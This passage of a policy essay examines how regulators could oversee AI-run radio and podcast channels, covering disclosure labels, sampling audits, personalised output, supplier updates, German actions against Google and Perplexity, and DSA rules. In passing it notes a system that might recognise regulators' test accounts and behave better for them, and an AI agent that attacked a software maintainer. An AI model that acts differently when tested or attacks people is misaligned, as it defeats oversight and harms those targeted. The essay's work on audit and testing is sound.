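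Two other Californian laws concern advertisements. One requires a spoken notice in a political radio advertisement if AI has generated or substantially altered it in a way that could mislead listeners (Loeb & Loeb's *California Enacts 18 New AI Laws* (2024)). The other, signed on 16 September 2026, makes advertisers disclose AI-generated performers. It takes effect in January 2027 (Satellifacts' *Les publicités produites par IA devront le mentionner* (2026)), and its definition of a performer includes a voice (Jablon and Malouf's *New York Started It, California Looks to Be Next* (2026)). Legislators added audio advertisements during the bill's passage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The advertising industry opposed the law as a severe burden on "ordinary commercial speech" (MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026)).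 New York's similar law, which has applied since June 2026 (WDBO's *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026)), exempts audio advertisements.

From January, a synthetic voice in a thirty-second advertisement on a Californian station will therefore need a disclosure, but none of these laws requires one for a synthetic presenter who hosts the four hours of programming around it. In *Special Report*, the communications lawyer Gregg Skall (2026) advises every station that uses AI to go further than the law requires by adopting a policy on disclosure, consent and payment, and by obtaining written statements from advertisers and programme suppliers about their own use of AI. Stations already make a similar inquiry about sponsors and could put both questions on the same form.

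### Do labels change what people believe?

The German media authorities surveyed internet users about AI in journalism for a study called *Transparenz-Check*, and a large majority wanted media companies to label AI content. Surveys like this are weak evidence that labels work, because few people refuse more information, but they do show that audiences care whether a voice is a machine. Listeners often cannot tell by ear. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, people identified AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time.

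A label's design affects whether people notice it. In user tests of the EU's icons, labels with words did better than icons alone, according to Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*. That supports using a plain sentence on the radio, not just a tone that listeners would have to learn.

People can notice a label without discounting the message. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. The argument moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved. If the same is true of radio, telling listeners that an AI presented the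 Claude station would not have made its campaign much less persuasive.

Labels affected belief more when the content was misleading pictures. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) found that every label they tested made people less likely to believe the claims attached to AI-generated images. But labels that only identified the image as AI-made did little to reduce people's willingness to engage with the posts. The difference from the Gallegos experiment makes sense because a picture is no longer evidence that something happened once people learn it is artificial, while an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it. A label should therefore help most when an AI channel plays a supposed recording of an event, and least when it gives an opinion.

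A clear warning does not always stop a fake video from influencing people. In three experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of someone apparently confessing to wrongdoing. Even after a specific warning that the video was fake, many participants still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

Labels can also make people doubt accurate material. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, even if it was true or a human had written it. Labelling it "false" had about three times the effect. Participants seemed to assume that AI had done all the work, and the effect disappeared when the researchers told them it had played a smaller part.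 Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found in an experiment that AI labels also reduced trust in news articles, but by less if the articles listed their sources.

These results suggest that "made with AI" alone is a poor label for a radio station. A station could help listeners more by also announcing whether anyone checks the words, for example with "An AI presents this station, and nobody reviews the news before you hear it". This would distinguish an unsupervised channel from a station like Couleur 3, where people read every text before it airs.

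All these experiments used text, images, video or short clips. None tested a spoken announcement on a station that people leave on for hours, where listeners may notice the tenth repetition no more than they notice the call letters. A regulator could test this cheaply by playing an hour of AI radio to several groups, with the announcement at a different interval for each, and asking them afterwards who had been speaking.

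## Which features of AI channels have no counterpart in broadcasting?

A label helps listeners only if a regulator can check that the channel plays it. This is simple for a licensed station, because it has a fixed frequency, sends the same signal to everyone and has an owner whose address the regulator knows. An AI channel may be one of thousands from the same company, or say something different to each listener. It may also depend on a model that its operator does not control, or come from a country where the regulator has no power. Broadcast law offers little help with these problems, but other fields of law have dealt with similar ones.

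### Shows that cost a dollar an episode

Inception Point AI releases about 3,000 podcast episodes a week and spends about $1 on each, according to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*. Its chief executive, Jeanine Wright, said that at this price "you can take a lot of risks". The company had 4,749 shows on the podcast host Spreaker at the time of Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI. It shows*. Siobhan McHugh, a podcast producer and scholar, says the company's list had passed 10,000 titles by spring 2026. Advertisements play before each show, she explains, so the producer earns money even from listeners who leave within two minutes. If an advertiser paid two cents per download, fifty downloads would cover the cost of an episode.

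Many other producers do the same. The Podcast Index, an open directory, classed 4,243 of 10,871 new entries over nine days in April 2026 as probably AI-made, or 39%. The Donut's *Over a third of new podcast episodes are now AI-generated* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes these entries as episodes. They are probably new shows, since Inception Point alone would have released almost 3,900 episodes in that time. Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones* reports that on a single day, AI may have produced 45.7% of new shows and only 44.6% looked legitimate. All these percentages are rough because the Podcast Index relies on AI to identify AI-made podcasts.

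The FCC's *Broadcast Station Totals as of June 30, 2026* (2026) lists 15,666 licensed AM and FM stations in the United States. If the April count was of shows, AI producers were launching about 470 a day, enough to exceed the number of licensed stations in five weeks. That pace may not last. Barrett Media (2026) reported that another directory, Listen Notes, recorded 7,967 new podcasts of all kinds in May, about 30% fewer than in April.

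Measured in hours, however, licensed radio stations produce far more than Inception Point. If the company's episodes average 15 minutes, it produces 750 hours of audio a week, which 19 people could listen to working full time. The licensed stations, broadcasting around the clock, transmit about 2.6 million hours a week. The FCC has never listened to more than a tiny part of that. It relies on each licensee to know what its station airs and on the audience to complain.

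Cheap production undermines both staff review and listener complaints. Even if Inception Point's eight employees did nothing but listen, they could hear less than half of a week's output, and few episodes have enough listeners to produce a complaint. Licensing each show separately would not help, because the company could replace a banned show for a few dollars.

Tax offices face a similar problem, since they receive far more returns than they can check. They make taxpayers keep records, audit a sample and penalise the errors they find. A media regulator could do the same with podcasts. If one episode in a hundred contained a serious fault, a random sample of 300 would include at least one faulty episode 95% of the time, and two people could listen to the sample in a week. If only one episode in 3,000 was faulty, the same sample would miss it nine times out of ten. Sampling can therefore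 show how careful an operator is, but it will rarely find the one episode that defames somebody, so the victim would still have to complain. The penalty should depend on the error rate across all the operator's shows, so that the operator cannot avoid it by deleting the faulty episodes.

Software can search much more widely than people can. According to a document submitted to the Landtag Schleswig-Holstein, a state parliament, the German media authorities have developed a tool called KIVI that searches public websites and social platforms for unlawful content by keyword and link. When it finds a suspicious page, it follows that page's links to others. A draft treaty among the German states, which reached Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, in August 2026, contains specific rules for KIVI and would make the media authorities responsible for supervising media-related duties under EU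 laws, including the AI Act. A similar tool could search transcripts of 10,000 podcasts overnight, but it could not find material that the operator never made public.

### When each listener hears something different

So far, AI channels mostly give their whole audience the same words. But software that generates speech in real time could make a separate programme for each listener, with different news stories, advertisements and tone. The persuasion experiments suggest that tailoring an argument adds little to its effect, so the greater problem for a regulator may be getting evidence of what each listener heard.

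The volunteers who monitored WLBT in 1964 could prove what the station had broadcast because everyone in Jackson received the same signal. On a personalised station, a complaint that gave the date, time and programme would match thousands of different broadcasts. A politician whom the presenter insulted might never hear of it or be able to reply to the same people, and the same problem arises when a chatbot advises voters.

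Personalised output also fits awkwardly into legal categories. German law limits broadcasting to linear services, which excludes AI search answers. In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (2026), an opinion for the media authorities, the law professors Jan Oster and Christoph Busch considered whether such answers might be private communication instead. They concluded that the answers are "mass individual communication", a term that German scholars had already used for social networks. A service that answers millions of people separately only appears to be having a private conversation with each of them. By the same reasoning, a personalised station would still fall under media law even if it no longer counted as broadcasting.

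A regulator could borrow a method from housing law to find out what an AI station tells different listeners. American civil rights groups send pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to ask the same landlord about the same flat. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue over being falsely told that nothing was available, even though she had never intended to rent. A regulator could likewise create fictional listeners who differ only in age, location or politics and compare what the station tells each of them.

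Researchers already test chatbots with planned questions, as the Dutch data protection authority did with its fictional voters. For *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus* (2025), Vogler, Udris and colleagues at the University of Zurich asked ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, a broad set of questions about current events to see how often the answers drew on professional news media. Testing a personalised station would take longer, because its presenter might need weeks to learn a listener's habits before treating them differently.

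PABeLA, a joint project of the Saarland media authority and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, may eventually automate tests of this kind. Its name is a German abbreviation for a test laboratory that automatically assesses AI systems based on language models. The authority's director, Meyer, wants such systems to meet legal standards that include non-discrimination, the protection of sources, and care over disinformation and content unsuitable for children. She also wants them to resist prompt injection, and wants the law to take precedence over a company's terms of use and any biases a model has learned.

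Meyer does not describe a test method, and some of her standards would be easier for a laboratory to apply than others. A laboratory could give a system the profile of a ten-year-old and check whether it produced pornography. Disinformation is harder to test for because German law does not generally require people who publish content to tell the truth, as Oster and Busch point out. Showing that an answer was false would therefore not be enough to show that it was unlawful.

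Tests can also miss faults or measure the wrong behaviour. If a presenter makes a false accusation in one answer out of fifty, twenty test questions will miss it two times out of three. An operator might also recognise the regulator's accounts and treat them better than real listeners. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

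Retained logs would deal with both problems, because a regulator could compare its test results with a random sample of what real listeners heard. Storage would be cheap. If 10,000 people each heard a different hour of speech every day, two years of transcripts would fill about 400 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, as it is with chatbots' records of voters' questions, so the operator should store transcripts separately from names and give the regulator only the transcripts. Listeners should be able to download their own transcripts to attach to complaints.

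### One supplier behind many channels

A fault in broadcasting usually stays at one station. A network can send a bad programme to hundreds of stations, but everyone can see which programme it was, and each licensee can drop it. When a supplier updates an AI model, the presenters at the stations that use it begin to talk differently, as the Gemini station's presenter on Andon FM did after a change of model, and the operators have no programme to reject. If this happened at a thousand stations, each operator might look for the cause in their own instructions.

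A rule in Saarland shows the limits of regulating each operator separately. Broadcasters there notify the media authority when they plan a substantial and lasting change to their programming. Under Landesmedienanstalt Saarland's *KI-Produktionssatzung* (2025), the authority then considers how using AI in production affects diversity of opinion. The rule would work well if a station decided to replace its newsroom with a language model, but it would probably not cover a supplier's update to that model, which the station did not plan and might not notice.

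Aviation law divides responsibility in a way that would suit AI channels better. An airline is responsible for its own aircraft, but the manufacturer must report dangerous defects to the regulator, which can then order every owner of that aircraft type to make the same repair. A model supplier could similarly have to warn operators before changing a model, keep the old version available for some weeks and report serious faults that appeared on several channels. The operator would still be responsible for its own output. A legislature should limit repair orders to faults such as invented emergencies and fictitious sponsors, so that governments cannot use the orders to control opinions.

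These duties would matter less for models that operators download and run themselves. The supplier cannot alter those copies, which prevents it from suddenly changing a thousand stations but also from repairing faults in the models.

The EU's AI Act already places duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, but these serve other purposes. Oster and Busch mention two of them, a policy on respecting copyright and a published summary of the training data. These give outsiders some information about how the company made the model, but they would not help an operator whose AI presenter had started talking nonsense.

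### The German action against Google and Perplexity

The German media authorities have tried another approach, treating the company behind an AI service as the publisher of its answers. Their joint commission, the ZAK, decided on 14 July 2026 that German media law applies to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* (2026) gives the date. The ZAK also ruled against Perplexity. According to Politik & Kultur's *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen*, the authority for Berlin and Brandenburg spent five months on the Perplexity case, and the authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein handled Google's.

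According to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*, the ZAK regards the text of an AI answer as the company's own content, so the company cannot use the EU rule that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The ZAK also considers the company a "media intermediary" under the *Medienstaatsvertrag*, because it chooses which links to other people's content appear beside the answer and so affects which news sites people find. Intermediaries must disclose how they select and rank content, and must not discriminate against journalistic offerings.

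The ZAK found that Google had broken both of these rules, the second by placing its own summaries above links to journalism. Perplexity had not made the required disclosures and had no authorised representative in Germany. The decisions took effect immediately, and each company had a month to appeal. The Decoder doubts that moving the links higher would achieve much, because studies show that people rarely click on them once they have an answer. Google disputes those studies.

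Oster and Busch's June opinion supports treating AI answers as the company's own content. They give the example of an AI system that condenses a scholarly article into bullet points. The scholar did not write the bullet points and might disagree with them, so they must belong to the company. Passages that the system clearly marks as quotations are an exception.

German courts had taken a similar view of a much simpler technology. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on Google's autocomplete feature, which had linked a businessman's name with the word "fraud". It held that the suggestions were Google's own content because Google's program had made the connection, but it required Google to check a suggestion only after someone had complained. A Munich court refused to apply this lenient standard when it held Google liable for a false AI Overview in May 2026.

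The opinion also identifies a weakness in the publisher approach. If an AI search service invents a story that could influence a federal election, the company is liable as the publisher only if the story breaks a law, for example by defaming someone, and most false stories break none. Journalists must also follow professional standards, but this duty does not apply to AI answers because German law associates journalism with human review. Oster and Busch propose a new legal category for AI search services, whose providers would have to name and link their sources, explain how they select them, disclose how they target users, and appoint someone in Germany to receive legal documents.

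The search cases did not raise the question of who is responsible when one company supplies the model and another runs the service, because Google does both. An AI radio station can raise it. If a station in Leipzig uses an American company's model, the station is the publisher under the German reasoning and would be responsible for the model's mistakes. The supplier would be no easier to hold to account than before.

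### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU has placed a model supplier under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA). On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a status for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026).

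From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, fundamental rights, children and public security, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must also pay for independent audits, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that OpenAI must also consider risks to media pluralism, and that approved researchers will be able to request data from the company. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

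These duties make the company look for harmful patterns across the whole service, which suits a system that talks to millions of people separately. Unlike a fairness doctrine, they do not require balance in any particular answer. But the company chooses the methods and writes the assessment itself, so the assessment's reliability depends heavily on the auditors and researchers who check it.

The designation's legal basis is open to dispute. Oster and Busch argued in June that the DSA covers services that pass on other people's information, and that an AI answer is the company's own information. They also saw a risk that the Commission and the German authorities would both claim jurisdiction. On the other hand, the EU intended the DSA to be neutral about technology when it adopted the law in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The two positions are partly compatible, since a company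 can owe a search engine's duties without being protected from liability for its answers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the dispute.

The designation has a large gap for AI channels. It covers ChatGPT, which people use directly, but a radio station normally buys access to the underlying model as a business customer, so its listeners are not among the 159 million. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission could examine ChatGPT's ordinary chat function as a "related system", but including the stations that OpenAI supplies would go a step further.

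Large platforms that carry AI channels have DSA duties as well, and they can see patterns across channels that a single operator cannot. If 300 AI channels on a video platform began repeating the same false story on the same day, the platform could notice and trace the story to a shared model. It could limit the story's spread but could not repair the model, so a workable law would require the platform to report such patterns and the model's supplier to investigate them.

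### Channels run from abroad

Broadcasters found ways to escape national regulation long before the internet. In the 1960s, pirate radio stations such as Radio Caroline played pop music to Britain from ships anchored outside its territorial waters. Parliament could not license the ships, so a 1967 law made it a crime for British people to work on them, supply them or buy advertising from them. Most of the stations closed, but Radio Caroline continued with supplies from the Netherlands until March 1968, when the company that serviced its ships towed them away over unpaid bills.

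Offshore pirate radio broadcasters needed a ship, fuel and food, so governments could put pressure on them in several ways. An AI channel needs only a server and, to earn money, a payment account. Its operator can set up both in another country within an hour and may not give a real name, like the person behind the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer.

It is easier to enforce rules against some large foreign companies because they earn too much in Europe to leave. The Commission has imposed about €870 million in fines under the DSA, and Hajdari lists €550 million against the Chinese shopping site AliExpress, €200 million against its rival Temu and €120 million against X. But enforcement carries a diplomatic risk, because the Trump administration has threatened to retaliate against countries whose digital rules target American companies.

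None of this would deter someone who runs a channel from a rented server and has no assets in Europe, and neither would the threat of losing a licence. Drivers pose a similar problem because they can cause far more damage than they could pay for, so most countries require them to carry insurance. A legislature could require AI channels above a certain audience size to carry liability insurance, so that people they defamed could collect damages. Insurers would have a reason to ask about logs and stop controls before setting a price. Operators who hide would not buy insurance voluntarily, but a platform could ask for proof of it before paying their share of advertising income.

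### Hosts, directories and payment services

Regulators can also act through the companies a channel depends on, most directly its podcast host. Spreaker carried thousands of Inception Point's shows and could have removed them all with one decision.

Podcast directories already remove AI shows without an order from a regulator. Listen Notes told Barrett Media that it had deleted more than 63,000 AI-generated fake podcasts in 13 months. The Podcast Index publishes a list of new shows that its software has marked as spam, phishing or "low-effort AI", which hosts and apps can use as a filter. Unlike phishing, which is a crime, "low-effort" is only a judgment about quality. About 6,600 of the Index's new entries in April did not look AI-made. If the software wrongly flagged even 2% of human-made shows, roughly 130 producers could have disappeared from several apps within nine days, perhaps without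 learning why.

Regulators could also act through payment services. A 2006 American law against illegal online gambling requires banks and card networks to block payments to such sites, many of which operate from abroad. A similar rule could cut off the advertising income of an AI channel that kept defaming people and ignored court orders. It would not stop a channel that someone ran for political reasons at their own expense.

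Officials can misuse this pressure because card companies have little reason to defend a small customer. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, urged Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site that he associated with sex trafficking. Both companies quickly complied, although no court had ordered it. A federal appeals court held that Dart had violated the First Amendment by threatening official action to shut down a publisher, including the lawful advertisements it carried.

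Making internet providers block a channel risks still more damage. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2002 that made providers block sites with child sexual abuse images. The providers often blocked IP addresses that many unrelated sites shared. They cut off more than a million lawful sites while trying to block fewer than 400, and a federal court struck the law down in 2004.

A regulator should approach the operator first and turn to the host only if the operator cannot be found or refuses to act. Orders to payment services and access providers should need a judge's approval, name the channel and expire after a fixed period. The operator should be able to challenge each order. If a real person with a real complaint does so, the challenge would also give the regulator its first chance to learn who runs the channel.
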